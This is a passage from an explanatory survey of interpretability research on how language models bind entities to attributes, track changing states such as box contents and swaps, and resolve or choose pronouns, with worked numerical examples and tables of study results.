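As an invented example, suppose the positional curve adds 1 to the score for "jam", 0.6 to its neighbours "ale" and "pie", and 0.13 to "tea". The lexical pointer adds 2 to "ale", and the reflexive pointer adds 1 to "pie". The total scores are then 2.6 for "ale", 1.6 for "pie", 1 for "jam" and 0.13 for "tea", which a softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.60, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.05. "Jam" ranks third even though it is at the centre of the positional curve.

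To see how well the formula predicts a model's probabilities, the researchers used a similarity score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p$ is the predicted distribution, $q$ the model's own and $m$ the average of the two, the score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The similarity score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never overlap. On the music task with 20 groups, the formula averaged 0.95 for Gemma 2 2B. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.5 from assigning every group the same probability.

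The 0.44 understates how well position predicts the model's choices, because it comes from a version that puts all the probability on one exact group and so scores close to zero whenever the model chooses a neighbour. With a bell curve in place of the exact group, position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which entity in the group the question asked for. Much of the improvement over the older account therefore comes from making position approximate. The other mechanisms still matter. Removing the reflexive term lowered the full formula's score from 0.95 to 0.69 on questions about the first entity in a group, and removing the lexical term lowered it from 0.94 to 0.75 on questions about the last.

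### Several facts about each entity

These lists place each entity in a single group, but a longer text usually returns to the same person with new facts. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, who had identified ordering IDs, extended that work to such texts in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. Their stories give four facts about each of three entities, such as the cities where a person was born and now lives. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, the activation at each fact encodes two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. Plotted along two directions, these activations form a grid with one cell for each combination of entity and relation.

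Analogy questions tested whether the models use this grid. In one story, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The question gives "Sean to Perm" as an example and asks for the equivalent for Jose. To answer "Berlin", the model has to take the relation from "Perm" and the entity from "Jose". Shifting the activation at the example city by one step along the relation axis lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the city in the next cell.

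The grid adds a second coordinate to the order of mention, but the experiments used only three entities, so they can't show whether the grid blurs in the middle of a long list. The grid also reflects meaning, since relations with similar meanings lie close together. The stories were synthetic, and in a collection of real documents the researchers found the grid only where the text resembled their training examples.

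Some sentences require a model to record facts about two entities at a single token. *Slot Machines* gives the example "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." In the first sentence, "food" is the object of both verbs, so at that token the model must record both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet struggled with questions about such sentences, while the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them.

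### Distance and filler

In a conversation, other text usually separates the entities. Gur-Arieh and colleagues imitated this in the boxes task by inserting filler that mentions no entities, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. They used up to 500 tokens per gap, or about 10,000 in total. In Gemma 2 2B, the balance between the mechanisms changed little at first, even when the text became ten times longer. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied somewhat more on position, although the positional information was also becoming less precise. At 10,000 tokens, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the very first group. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why language models often fail to use information in the middle of long inputs, an effect known as "lost in the middle".

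Filler can reduce accuracy more when it comes between the list and the question. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave eight open models a list of eight entities, each with a one-word task, and then asked for one of the tasks. Median accuracy was 54% without filler and 20% after 256 tokens of it, not far above the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight tasks at random. Entities early in the list had an advantage, but the last ones did not, possibly because they were no longer recent after the filler. Wrong answers came from neighbouring entries no more often than chance would predict, so the clustering that Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw in patched runs may not occur in ordinary mistakes.

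Training can reduce the problem. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B, an open-weight model from Tencent, through extra training on long texts. At first the model predicted answers poorly when the relevant passage was 30% to 80% of the way through an input of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, but this weakness shrank substantially with further training. Competition from other information may be harder to remove. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters and found that accuracy kept falling as interfering information accumulated, regardless of input length.

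These results suggest that when a referent was named many turns ago, the number of other people and things in the conversation matters at least as much as the number of words. If the user mentions the grandmother's warfarin in the opening message, its position in the order should remain fairly distinct. But if it comes up midway through a long discussion of several relatives and their medicines, the positional pointer may be too vague to single it out, and the model would have to rely on the link between "warfarin" and "grandmother". As in CausalToM, the questions name the person or object they are about, so these results don't show whether the lexical mechanism would work as well with "she" as with a name.

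## Tracking entities whose state changes

In most of the experiments on binding and lookbacks, nothing changes once the text has introduced it. In a real conversation, the grandmother's doctor may stop the warfarin and prescribe something else, and "it" in the next question then means the new drug. A model could handle this in two ways. It could revise a picture of the whole situation after every sentence, or it could work out the current state only when a question calls for it. A small version of the boxes task shows the difference:

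> The key is in Box 1, the map is in Box 2. Put the cup into Box 1. Remove the key from Box 1. Box 1 contains the …

| Text read so far | If the model updates as it reads | If the model waits for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Opening description | Box 1: key. Box 2: map. | Key linked to Box 1, map linked to Box 2 |
| "Put the cup into Box 1" | Box 1: key, cup. Box 2: map. | The same links, plus cup linked to Box 1 |
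| "Remove the key from Box 1" | Box 1: cup. Box 2: map. | The same links, plus a mark that the key has gone |
| "Box 1 contains the" | Reads off "cup" | Collects key and cup, drops the key, answers "cup" |

Both methods give "cup", so a correct answer doesn't show which one a model uses.

### Looking for a running picture

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang and colleagues tested whether CodeLlama-13B keeps a continuously updated record of what each box contains. They trained two sets of probes on the activation at "the", the last word before the answer. The first set predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, held each of 100 objects. The second set predicted only whether an object was in the box in the question. On objects that the text had mentioned, the first set scored below 0.3 in every layer, where guessing would score about 0.12. The second set scored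 close to 0.9, where guessing would score 0.5. Llama-3.1-70B, which they used as a check, showed the same pattern.

The 0.9 overstates how well the probes work, because most of the objects mentioned are not in the box in question, and a probe that usually predicts an object is absent will usually be right. The probes identified 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be in the box were actually there.

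A model could keep track of the boxes after each instruction by storing a box's new contents at that box's number, rather than at the last word. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the box numbers found 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they reported were correct. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%.

Tang and colleagues found that the earlier and final contents of a box become readable at about the same depth in the model. If the model waited for the question and then replayed the instructions one layer at a time, the earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model instead gathers the relevant pieces in parallel once it knows which box matters.

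One weakness is that the models often did the task badly in the form used for probing, which included no examples. With a single instruction affecting the box, CodeLlama-13B listed the contents correctly 5.1% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 28.8%. Two worked examples in the prompt raised Llama's accuracy to 91.3%, but the probes did not cover that setting. The replay test at least used only questions the model had answered correctly, but a model that tracks boxes reliably could still use a different method.

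### Adding an object, and removing one

CodeLlama-13B does better on single instructions, at least in the first word of its answer, which was right 91% of the time after a "put" and 84% after a "remove". Tang and colleagues used these cases to find out how the model processes each instruction.

The model tracks an object added to a box ("Put the watch into Box 1") with much the same machinery as an object described as already there ("the peach is in Box 1"). Path patching revealed the same four groups of attention heads that earlier work had found for boxes whose contents never change. The heads that retrieve the object and those that supply its location overlapped considerably between the two kinds of sentence. The heads that first link an object to its box were mostly different, but each set could replace the other. Both circuits also transmitted an object's place in the order through the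 same small set of directions. However, when asked about a box with one original and one added object, the model usually named only one of them, and it gave the complete list 19% of the time.

Removal is harder to study because a correct answer simply omits the removed object. Tang and colleagues compared objects' scores with and without a "remove" sentence in the text. Adding the sentence raised most objects' scores, but the removed object's score rose much less, so that object dropped in the ranking. It also dropped, though not as far, when the sentence described removing it from a box that the question didn't ask about.

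They then trained probes to tell whether an object was absent from a box, present in it or removed from it. In early layers, the probes could read this both at the object's name and at the box number. To see which copy the model used, they erased the probe's directions at one token at a time. The removed object reappeared in the answer when they erased the directions at its name, but not when they erased them at the box number, even though the probes there were more accurate. The model therefore relies on a tag that marks the object as removed but doesn't record which box it came from.

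Some invented numbers show why this usually works. If each link to Box 1 adds 3 to an object's score and the tag subtracts 4, then in the example above the cup scores 3, the map 0 and the key −1, so the model answers "cup". If the last instruction were instead "Remove the key from Box 2", Box 1 should still contain the key and the cup, because there is no key in Box 2. But the tag also lowers the key's score to −1 here, so the model leaves it out. The original boxes task cannot reveal this mistake, because each object exists only once and every removal is valid.

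### Failures that the tag predicts

Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which a tag of this kind should cause errors, then tried to correct the errors by erasing the tag in one layer.

| Situation | Model | Object wrongly left out (%) | Errors repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't hold it | CodeLlama-13B | 84 | 66 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 49 | 59 |
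| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one | CodeLlama-13B | 56 | 73 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 27 | 74 |
| The text removes an object and later puts it into another box | CodeLlama-13B | 62 | 24 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 1 | 50 |

The second situation is the most convincing. The first doesn't have a completely clear answer, because a person told to remove the hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3 might assume that the speaker named the wrong box. The third requires the model to keep the instructions in order, which erasing a tag cannot fix. The larger model hardly ever failed in the third situation, so its 50% repair rate there is based on about three texts.

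The same mistake would matter in a conversation about medicines. If both grandparents take warfarin and the user says that the grandmother has stopped, a model with a tag on "warfarin" might treat the grandfather as having stopped too. Tang and colleagues didn't test such a case, and the larger model's lower error rates suggest that models rely less on the tag as they improve. They also saw signs of a second, weaker mechanism that does depend on the box, because an object's rank fell further when it was removed from the box in question than when it was removed from another box.

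### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a change that moves items without removing any. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then says that Boxes R and S swap items, and the question is what Box R contains. A model that updates as it reads would link Box R to the sock straight after the swap. A model could instead keep the original links and change which one it looks up when answering. If the binding IDs of Boxes R, S and T are 0, 1 and 2, a question about Box R would make this second model look up ID 1 instead of 0 and find "sock" where the text first mentioned it. A question about Box S would lead to ID 0 and the rabbit, and one about Box T would still lead to ID 2 and the toy.

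Patching experiments in Gemma 2 9B supported redirection. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. Oh and Demberg also patched the full stop after the swap, where the model should have a complete updated state if it builds one. This mainly affected the answer about one box. Patching the colon just before the answer had a larger effect, for questions about all three boxes. The model therefore encodes something about the swap before it reads the question, but applies it mainly when it answers. The results held with five boxes and a second, irrelevant swap.

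A small share of the attention heads was enough for most of the task:

| Model | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, circuit only | Accuracy, random heads | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

One group of these heads acts as the pointer in a lookback. The researchers copied its attention weights from a text in which the answer was the first object into the original text, where the answer was the second. This raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, by 6.79. In a control, they copied the weights from a text with different objects but with the answer in the same position as in the original, and the score of that text's answer rose by only 0.26. The weights evidently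 select a position in the text rather than a particular word.

In Gemma 2 9B, shifting the pointer's query from one binding ID to the other multiplied the ratio of attention on the wrong pair to attention on the right pair by about 14. Shifting the keys as well cancelled the effect, as expected if queries and keys have to match. In the Llama models, however, shifting the query did little and shifting both still had an effect, so these models seem to rely mostly on the keys.

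Oh and Demberg see their result as agreeing with that of Tang and colleagues, and it does on the main point. In both studies the original links stay in place, no complete updated picture appears, and the model works out the answer after it sees the question. The results differ in how specific the stored change is. The removal tag marks an object regardless of its box, whereas the swap changes which box's link the model follows. This difference may reflect the instructions. "Remove the jar from Box 2" names an object that a tag can mark, but "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" names only the boxes, and suppressing either object would give a wrong answer about the other box.

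### How many updates fit into one pass

Waiting for the question becomes harder when each update depends on the one before. If a text moves "the contents of Box 1" to Box 2 and then "the contents of Box 2" to Box 3, the model can't interpret the second instruction without the result of the first. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain why this is awkward for a transformer. Information moves only upwards through the layers. If the new state $s_t$ is computed from the previous state and the new input,

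$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

then $s_t$ has to lie in a higher layer than $s_{t-1}$. A model with 80 layers that took one step per layer would run out after at most 80 steps. The early layers at later words could not use the result either, because they do their work before it is available.

A model can save layers by combining updates in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, proved that a chain of $n$ dependent changes needs at least

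$$L_{\min} = \lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil$$

attention layers, on the assumption that one layer can connect a state only to those it directly depends on. Seven changes need three layers and a thousand need ten. In a test with chains of up to 15 steps, where the formula gives four layers, transformers with one, two and three layers reached 49.9%, 77.6% and 90.9% accuracy. They needed four or five to reach 100%.

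Because the minimum grows so slowly, it can't explain why a model with dozens of layers fails after seven instructions. The minimum describes the best possible arrangement, which training may not find. Some kinds of change also have a stricter limit. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) cites the case of five objects shuffled in arbitrary ways. No transformer with a fixed number of layers can track them through sequences of every length in a single pass, assuming the standard conjecture in complexity theory that $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$ (roughly, that some problems need circuits whose depth grows with the input). *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the shell game, in which a player follows a hidden ball, as an example of this hardest kind of tracking.

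Most instructions in the boxes task are easier than that. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changes to program variables into four levels. A variable may keep its first value, take a new stated value, change relative to its current value (as in $x + 5$), or exchange values with another variable. An instruction that names its object belongs to the second level, since the watch's location depends only on the last valid instruction about it. With no chain to work through, collecting the pieces in parallel is a good strategy for the task that Tang and colleagues used, and the error comes from a tag that ignores the box.

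On StateBench, the benchmark built on this hierarchy, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 did well on the first two levels but fell to chance on the last two once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Small transformers trained directly on exchanges didn't fully learn them, even at the lengths in their training data. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture that carries a state forward from token to token, did learn them at those lengths.

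### What models learn when they must follow shuffles

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families only on sequences of up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects. Many of the models learned the pairwise scheme that the theory suggests. The researchers found no sign that any model applied the shuffles one after another, a layer at a time, as they had thought a model might.

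For example, three cups might be swapped four times: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 1 and 3. The first two swaps together send the cup in position 1 to position 3, the one in 2 to 1 and the one in 3 to 2. The last two together send 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. A second layer can combine these two results, which shows that every cup ends up where it started. Before that second layer, the model has only rules for getting from one arrangement to another, with no record of where any cup is after the third swap.

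Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then found the right one among the rest by pairwise combination. Which method a model learned could depend solely on the order of its training data. Models without this shortcut generally handled longer sequences better, but both kinds were accurate only up to about their training length and failed abruptly beyond it.

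Li and colleagues leave open whether models use either method for ordinary language. The probing results are evidence against it in the boxes task. In the pairwise scheme, every token eventually receives the combined effect of everything up to that point, but the probes at the box numbers in CodeLlama-13B didn't find this combined effect. Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the wording. Their instructions name each object, so the model can go back and find it, whereas a model that reads only shuffles has to combine them.

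### Writing the state down

If a model writes "Box 1 now contains the cup" before it answers, it turns a result from its last layers into text that it can process again from the first layer. Each written step gives it another pass through all its layers. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ steps can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can solve. With written steps, one or two layers are enough for the five shuffled objects. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer with no limit on how much it writes can in principle carry out any computation.

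Written reasoning helps on problems with many dependent steps, though the clearest figures come from arithmetic, not entity tracking. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three open models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 23.1% to 91.1%, but the model scored 90.5% either way on multiple-choice science questions, which mostly call for a fact. Accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed roughly level with reasoning as the number of steps grew, whereas it fell without it.

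Tang and colleagues offer an additional explanation for the boxes, though they haven't tested it. The removal signal at the box number could support a correct update, but it fades as more instructions follow, while the cruder tag on the object stays strong. If the model wrote out intermediate states, the removal signal would have to last for only a sentence or two.

Writing a state down helps only if the model then uses it. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to choose a number and to answer guesses with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". The model chose 42 in its reasoning, but replied "lower" when the user guessed 42.

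### Changes that the text leaves unstated

The boxes texts name every object and state every change, but people often leave readers to infer a change. If Mary picks up a football and walks into the kitchen, the football is in the kitchen too, although the sentence about walking doesn't mention it. A model can't find that change by looking up the last sentence that mentions the football, so the results for boxes may not apply to texts like this.

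In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) used stories of this kind and read the activations of Qwen2.5-7B at the end of each sentence. A linear probe for each object's location was right 42.0% of the time. Liu then trained a decoder instead to track where each person was and who was holding what. The decoder accounted for how each new sentence changed the previous state, and a fixed rule placed every held object with its holder. This recovered 98.1% of the object locations, or 97.3% when the decoder could use only the story so far.

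The contrast suggests that the activations at the end of a sentence record what has just happened much more clearly than the resulting situation. Without the step that carries states forward, the same kind of decoder located people correctly only 50.9% of the time, even though the stories state their movements. The high scores therefore depend heavily on the decoder, which did the tracking itself and had the rule about held objects built in. Liu did not intervene on the model's activations, so it remains unclear whether Qwen2.5-7B computes the football's location when it reads that Mary has moved or only when it is asked.

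## How a model chooses and interprets pronouns

When a user who has mentioned their grandmother asks "Can she take it with ibuprofen?", the model has to interpret the pronouns by working out whom and what they stand for. When it replies "No, she shouldn't", it has to choose "she" over "he" or "they". A model can succeed at one task and fail at the other. It could copy "she" from the question without linking it to the grandmother, or find the right earlier sentence about a technician and still write "he" where the text has used "they".

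*Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) tested open models on three English datasets for each task and found that accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on prediction. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the task may not explain the whole difference. Gautam plausibly suggests that prediction is harder because, to fill a gap, a model has to learn which pronoun goes with which person, work out whom the gap refers to, and put the pronoun in the right grammatical form. Most experiments on models' internals have nevertheless used prediction, probably because the probability of a single next word is easy to measure.

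### Early work on attention heads

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, searched for coreference in the attention weights of BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole text at once. One head gave its highest weight to a correct antecedent for 65% of all mentions and 64% of pronouns. Always picking the nearest other mention scored 27%, and a set of hand-written rules scored 69%. These figures measure where the head attended, but don't show whether BERT used that information. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested which heads GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model almost always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", and they traced this to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from both occurrences, and a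 third group copies the remaining name. When the researchers disabled the copying heads, backup heads took over, so disabling a component can understate its importance. The task doesn't require resolving a pronoun, because the heads only have to find and output the name that isn't repeated.

### "Mary and her sister", "Mary and her bike"

Dang and colleagues studied how Qwen3-1.7B chooses between a singular and a plural pronoun. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the model can continue with "them" or "her". If a bike replaces the sister, only "her" makes sense, because people don't usually wave at bikes. The researchers took prompts where the model preferred "them" and patched in activations from the bike versions. If a head contributes to the plural, patching it should lower the probability of "them".

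| Head | Attention with "her sister" | Attention with "her bike" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13, head 6 | From "he" to "John" and from "her" to "Mary" | – |
| Layer 17, head 9 | From the last word to the whole phrase | From the last word only as far as "her" |
| Layer 23, heads 12 and 13 | From the last word to "Mary" and "sister" | From the last word to "Mary" |

Layer 23 was the only layer whose attention heads directly affected the choice of pronoun. The more its two selection heads attended to the second noun rather than the first, the more probable "them" became relative to the singular pronoun, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77.

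Patching the queries of these heads at the last word had no effect, while patching the keys and values at "sister" greatly reduced the probability of "them". The heads' queries therefore seem to work the same way in both sentences, but the information at the second noun differs. Some of that information comes from heads in layers 15 to 21, and head 9 of layer 17 has the strongest influence. Dang and colleagues suggest that this head assembles the group, based mainly on what it attends to from the last word. But a head writes its output at the position it attends from, here the last word, so this pattern can't explain how information about the group reaches "sister".

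The layer 13 head is the most relevant to interpretation. When Dang and colleagues added "them" to the end of the text, this head linked it to the whole phrase, most strongly to "sister" and "and". Intervening on the head changed the result by about 25%, but the researchers think the head may have no direct role in predicting the pronoun. They describe it as a map of which words corefer.

The language model's pronoun choices followed preferences that psychologists have found in people. In the researchers' statistical model, the probability of the plural exceeded that of the singular by 0.33 after "Mary and David" and by 0.13 after "Mary and her brother". The singular was more probable by 0.34 after "Mary with David" and by 0.53 after "Mary and her bike". Replacing a person with a bike also changes whether the second noun is alive, so some of the attention heads that respond to the replacement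 may register that change rather than form a group. Comparing "and" with "with" is especially useful because the same two people are present, and Dang and colleagues also ran patches using "with".

The study found similar circuits in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 medium, but all three models it examined are small. The texts follow two templates, and each group consists of two nouns in one phrase. The study doesn't cover a "they" whose antecedents appear in separate sentences, or an "it" that refers to things that have been joined, as when someone couples an engine to a boxcar and sends "it" somewhere. In a conversation about warfarin and ibuprofen, the "it" in "Is it safe?" may likewise refer to the combination.

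### Keeping to the right pronoun

A text about two people can test whether a model keeps track of which pronoun belongs to which person. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) call this ability pronoun fidelity and measure it with RUFF, a dataset they built of over five million short texts. In one text, an accountant has eaten a big meal and "her" stomach is full. The next sentence describes a tired taxpayer and uses "their". The model then has to fill the gap in "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns". The right answer is "her", and two human annotators each got 99.8% of such cases right.

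The researchers tested 37 models, the newest from the Llama 2 family. Adding one sentence about another person reduced accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five such sentences, the largest Llama 2 model was right 37% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing at random among the four pronoun sets. MosaicBERT, a far smaller model that reads in both directions, scored 87%. As distracting sentences were added, the share of errors that repeated the other person's pronoun rose to nearly 85% in left-to-right models such as Llama 2, while BERT-style models increasingly fell back on the pronoun they would have chosen without any context. Even the good scores may overstate the models' ability, because the first pronoun in a RUFF text is always the correct answer.

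Newer models do better, but not uniformly. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used a version with three pronouns, so chance is about 33%. One distracting sentence lowered Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 93.2% to 82.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 90.4% to 48.8%. Gautam compared six open models with versions trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, mostly mathematics, code and logic. The trained versions were 31% more accurate in relative terms across all the pronoun datasets, but they stayed close to chance on RUFF texts with a distractor. None of these models is a leading model of late 2026. The results are also limited to English, which has little grammatical gender. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) have built a German counterpart called GRUFF.

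### Swapping one part of a vector

Trinley and colleagues wanted to know what happens inside a model when it gets such a text right or wrong. They considered three influences on the model's choice of pronoun. For example, a text might refer to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", while the model prefers "he" for technicians without context.

| Influence | What determines the pronoun | Prediction for the technician |
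|---|---|---|
| Binding | The pronoun the text has given to this person | they |
| Recency | The last pronoun in the text | she |
| Stereotype | The pronoun the model associates with the occupation | he |

Patching a whole vector would transfer all three influences at once. The researchers therefore used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for a part of the vector carrying just one of them. The information seldom sits in particular entries of the vector, so the method first rotates the coordinate axes. It then swaps a few of the new coordinates between two runs and rotates back:

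$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(I - P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ is the vector in the run under study and $h_{\text{source}}$ is the vector from the other run. $R$ is the rotation, $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, and $P$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. In an invented example, the base vector is (4, 2), the source vector is (1, 3), and the pronoun depends on the first entry minus the second, which can't be read from either entry alone. The method keeps the base vector's sum, 6, and takes the source vector's difference, −2, which gives (2, 4).

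Training adjusts $R$ until the swaps produce the pronouns that the hypothesis predicts. The version that Trinley and colleagues used also learns how many coordinates to swap. They measured success by interchange intervention accuracy on texts held back from training. In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the best layer scored 0.62 to 1.00 for binding, 0.64 to 1.00 for recency, and 0.60 to 0.90 for stereotype. Each influence therefore has some set of directions that can change the answer. Because training rewards any directions that work, a good score doesn't guarantee that the model normally uses them as the hypothesis describes.

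A stricter test is to apply the directions found for one influence to texts that isolate another. In Qwen2.5-7B, the recency directions scored 0.90 on texts designed to isolate recency, while the binding and stereotype directions scored 0.32 and 0.39. On texts designed to isolate stereotype, the binding directions scored highest, at 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the stereotype directions. Binding and stereotype overlapped in the other models too. The overlap makes sense because both retrieve a pronoun through the occupation, binding from the text and stereotype from training. The experiments support a division into two parts better than the division into three described in the paper's abstract.

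"Stereotype" is also a loose term for the pronoun each model preferred without context, which is what the researchers measured. OLMo 2 1B preferred "he" even for receptionists, and OLMo 2 7B preferred "she" for engineers. In such models, the term covers a general default to one pronoun as much as an association between pronouns and particular jobs.

### How the influences combine

To see how the influences combine, Trinley and colleagues gave each candidate pronoun $a$ a score:

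$$\text{score}(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}\{a = g\} + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{a = r\} + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}\{a = s\}$$

Binding favours the pronoun $g$, recency favours $r$ and stereotype favours $s$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The formula resembles the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues used to combine the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Trinley and colleagues report that the mixture explains 91% to 99.5% of behaviour in ten models with up to 72 billion parameters.

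That percentage is the same Jensen–Shannon similarity score that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, not the share of answers that the mixture gets right. It is easy to score well with only three pronouns. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, predicting one third for each scores about 0.95.

Removing binding from the mixture never lowered the score by more than 0.024, and it raised OLMo 2 13B's score from 0.953 to 0.975. Using binding alone lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.915 to 0.700. Trinley and colleagues conclude that these models rely mainly on recency and stereotype. However, the formula may understate binding, because binding has a single weight, $w_G$, while recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for each pronoun. Those extra weights can also capture a model's general tendency to choose one pronoun.

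The researchers also looked for the attention heads that do the copying. Switching off 11 heads that seemed to retrieve a person together with their pronoun cut OLMo 2 1B's accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. This suggests that binding matters more in that model than the mixture implies, although stereotyping may depend on the same heads. The heads that repeat recent pronouns were harder to isolate because many contribute a little. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off just one of them raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Trinley and colleagues infer that the two kinds of copying compete, and that a model can fail even when it has the means to answer correctly. Each of these results comes from only 50 test texts.

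### Pronouns that are already in the text

Translation can test how a model interprets a pronoun. In one English sentence, a cook prepares soup for a housekeeper "because she helped clean the room". An Italian translator has to choose a masculine or feminine article for the housekeeper, and "she" refers to the housekeeper, so the article should be feminine. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) used 1,582 pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" or "she". A model passes a pair if it gets the gender right in both translations. The best of their translation models, TowerPlus, passed 64% of the pairs in Italian and 87% in Spanish. Gemma 2, the general-purpose model TowerPlus is built on, passed 10% in Italian and 20% in Spanish.

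They then ranked the attention heads by how strongly they attend to the pronoun while the model writes the article and noun, and switched off the top few. They used only sentences that the model had translated correctly. The table gives the share of Italian translations in which the preferred article changed gender.

| Translation model | Heads switched off | Feminine to masculine (%) | Masculine to feminine (%) |
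|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3 | 9.5 |
| GemmaX2 | 12 of 672 | 49.6 | 8.2 |
| TowerPlus | 7 of 672 | 27.2 | 0.6 |

Switching off random heads had almost no effect. French and Spanish showed the same pattern, with no more than 3% of heads switched off. The likely explanation is that these models use the masculine unless something overrides it. When Manna and colleagues replaced the pronoun with a neutral one, TowerPlus chose the masculine about 90% of the time. The default is therefore still right when a model loses the information from "he", but wrong when it loses the information from "she". The researchers can't exclude a separate mechanism for masculine pronouns, because they selected heads only by their direct attention to the pronoun.

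Unlike the attention patterns in BERT and Qwen3, this is causal evidence that a few heads carry information from a pronoun to the noun it describes. However, it concerns only gender. The score depends only on the profession the pronoun refers to, so a model that made both the cook and the housekeeper feminine would pass without identifying which of them "she" is.

Interpreting some pronouns also requires knowledge about people. Readers of "Mary asked her daughter Sally if she understood the assignment" usually take "she" to be Sally, because Mary wouldn't need to ask about her own understanding. If Mary asks her tutor instead, readers prefer Mary. Neither binding nor recency can explain this difference, because the two sentences have the same structure and only the relationship changes. In *The emergence of flexible perspective reasoning in large language models*, Leon Villagra, Simovic and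 Chambers altered models' activations to find out which layers affect this choice.

### What competition means for "it"

In the original conversation, "it" is easy to interpret because warfarin is the only drug mentioned before it. Suppose instead that the user writes, "My grandmother was prescribed warfarin. My neighbour takes paracetamol for her back," and then asks, "Can my grandmother take ibuprofen with it?" The grandmother's prescription suggests that "it" means warfarin. But paracetamol was mentioned more recently, and the model may also have learned to associate it with ibuprofen, because people often ask about taking the two together. Most adults can safely combine them, so a model that chose paracetamol could give a reassuring but dangerous answer.

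With invented weights of 2 for binding, 1.5 for recency and 1 for the association, warfarin scores 2 and paracetamol 2.5. A softmax gives them probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62. Lowering the recency weight to 0.5 would reverse the probabilities. In the first case, the link between the grandmother and warfarin is intact, but recency and the association together outweigh it. A probe might then find the right drug in the activations even though the answer is about the wrong one, much as Feng, Russell and Steinhardt's probes recovered facts that the model's answers contradicted.

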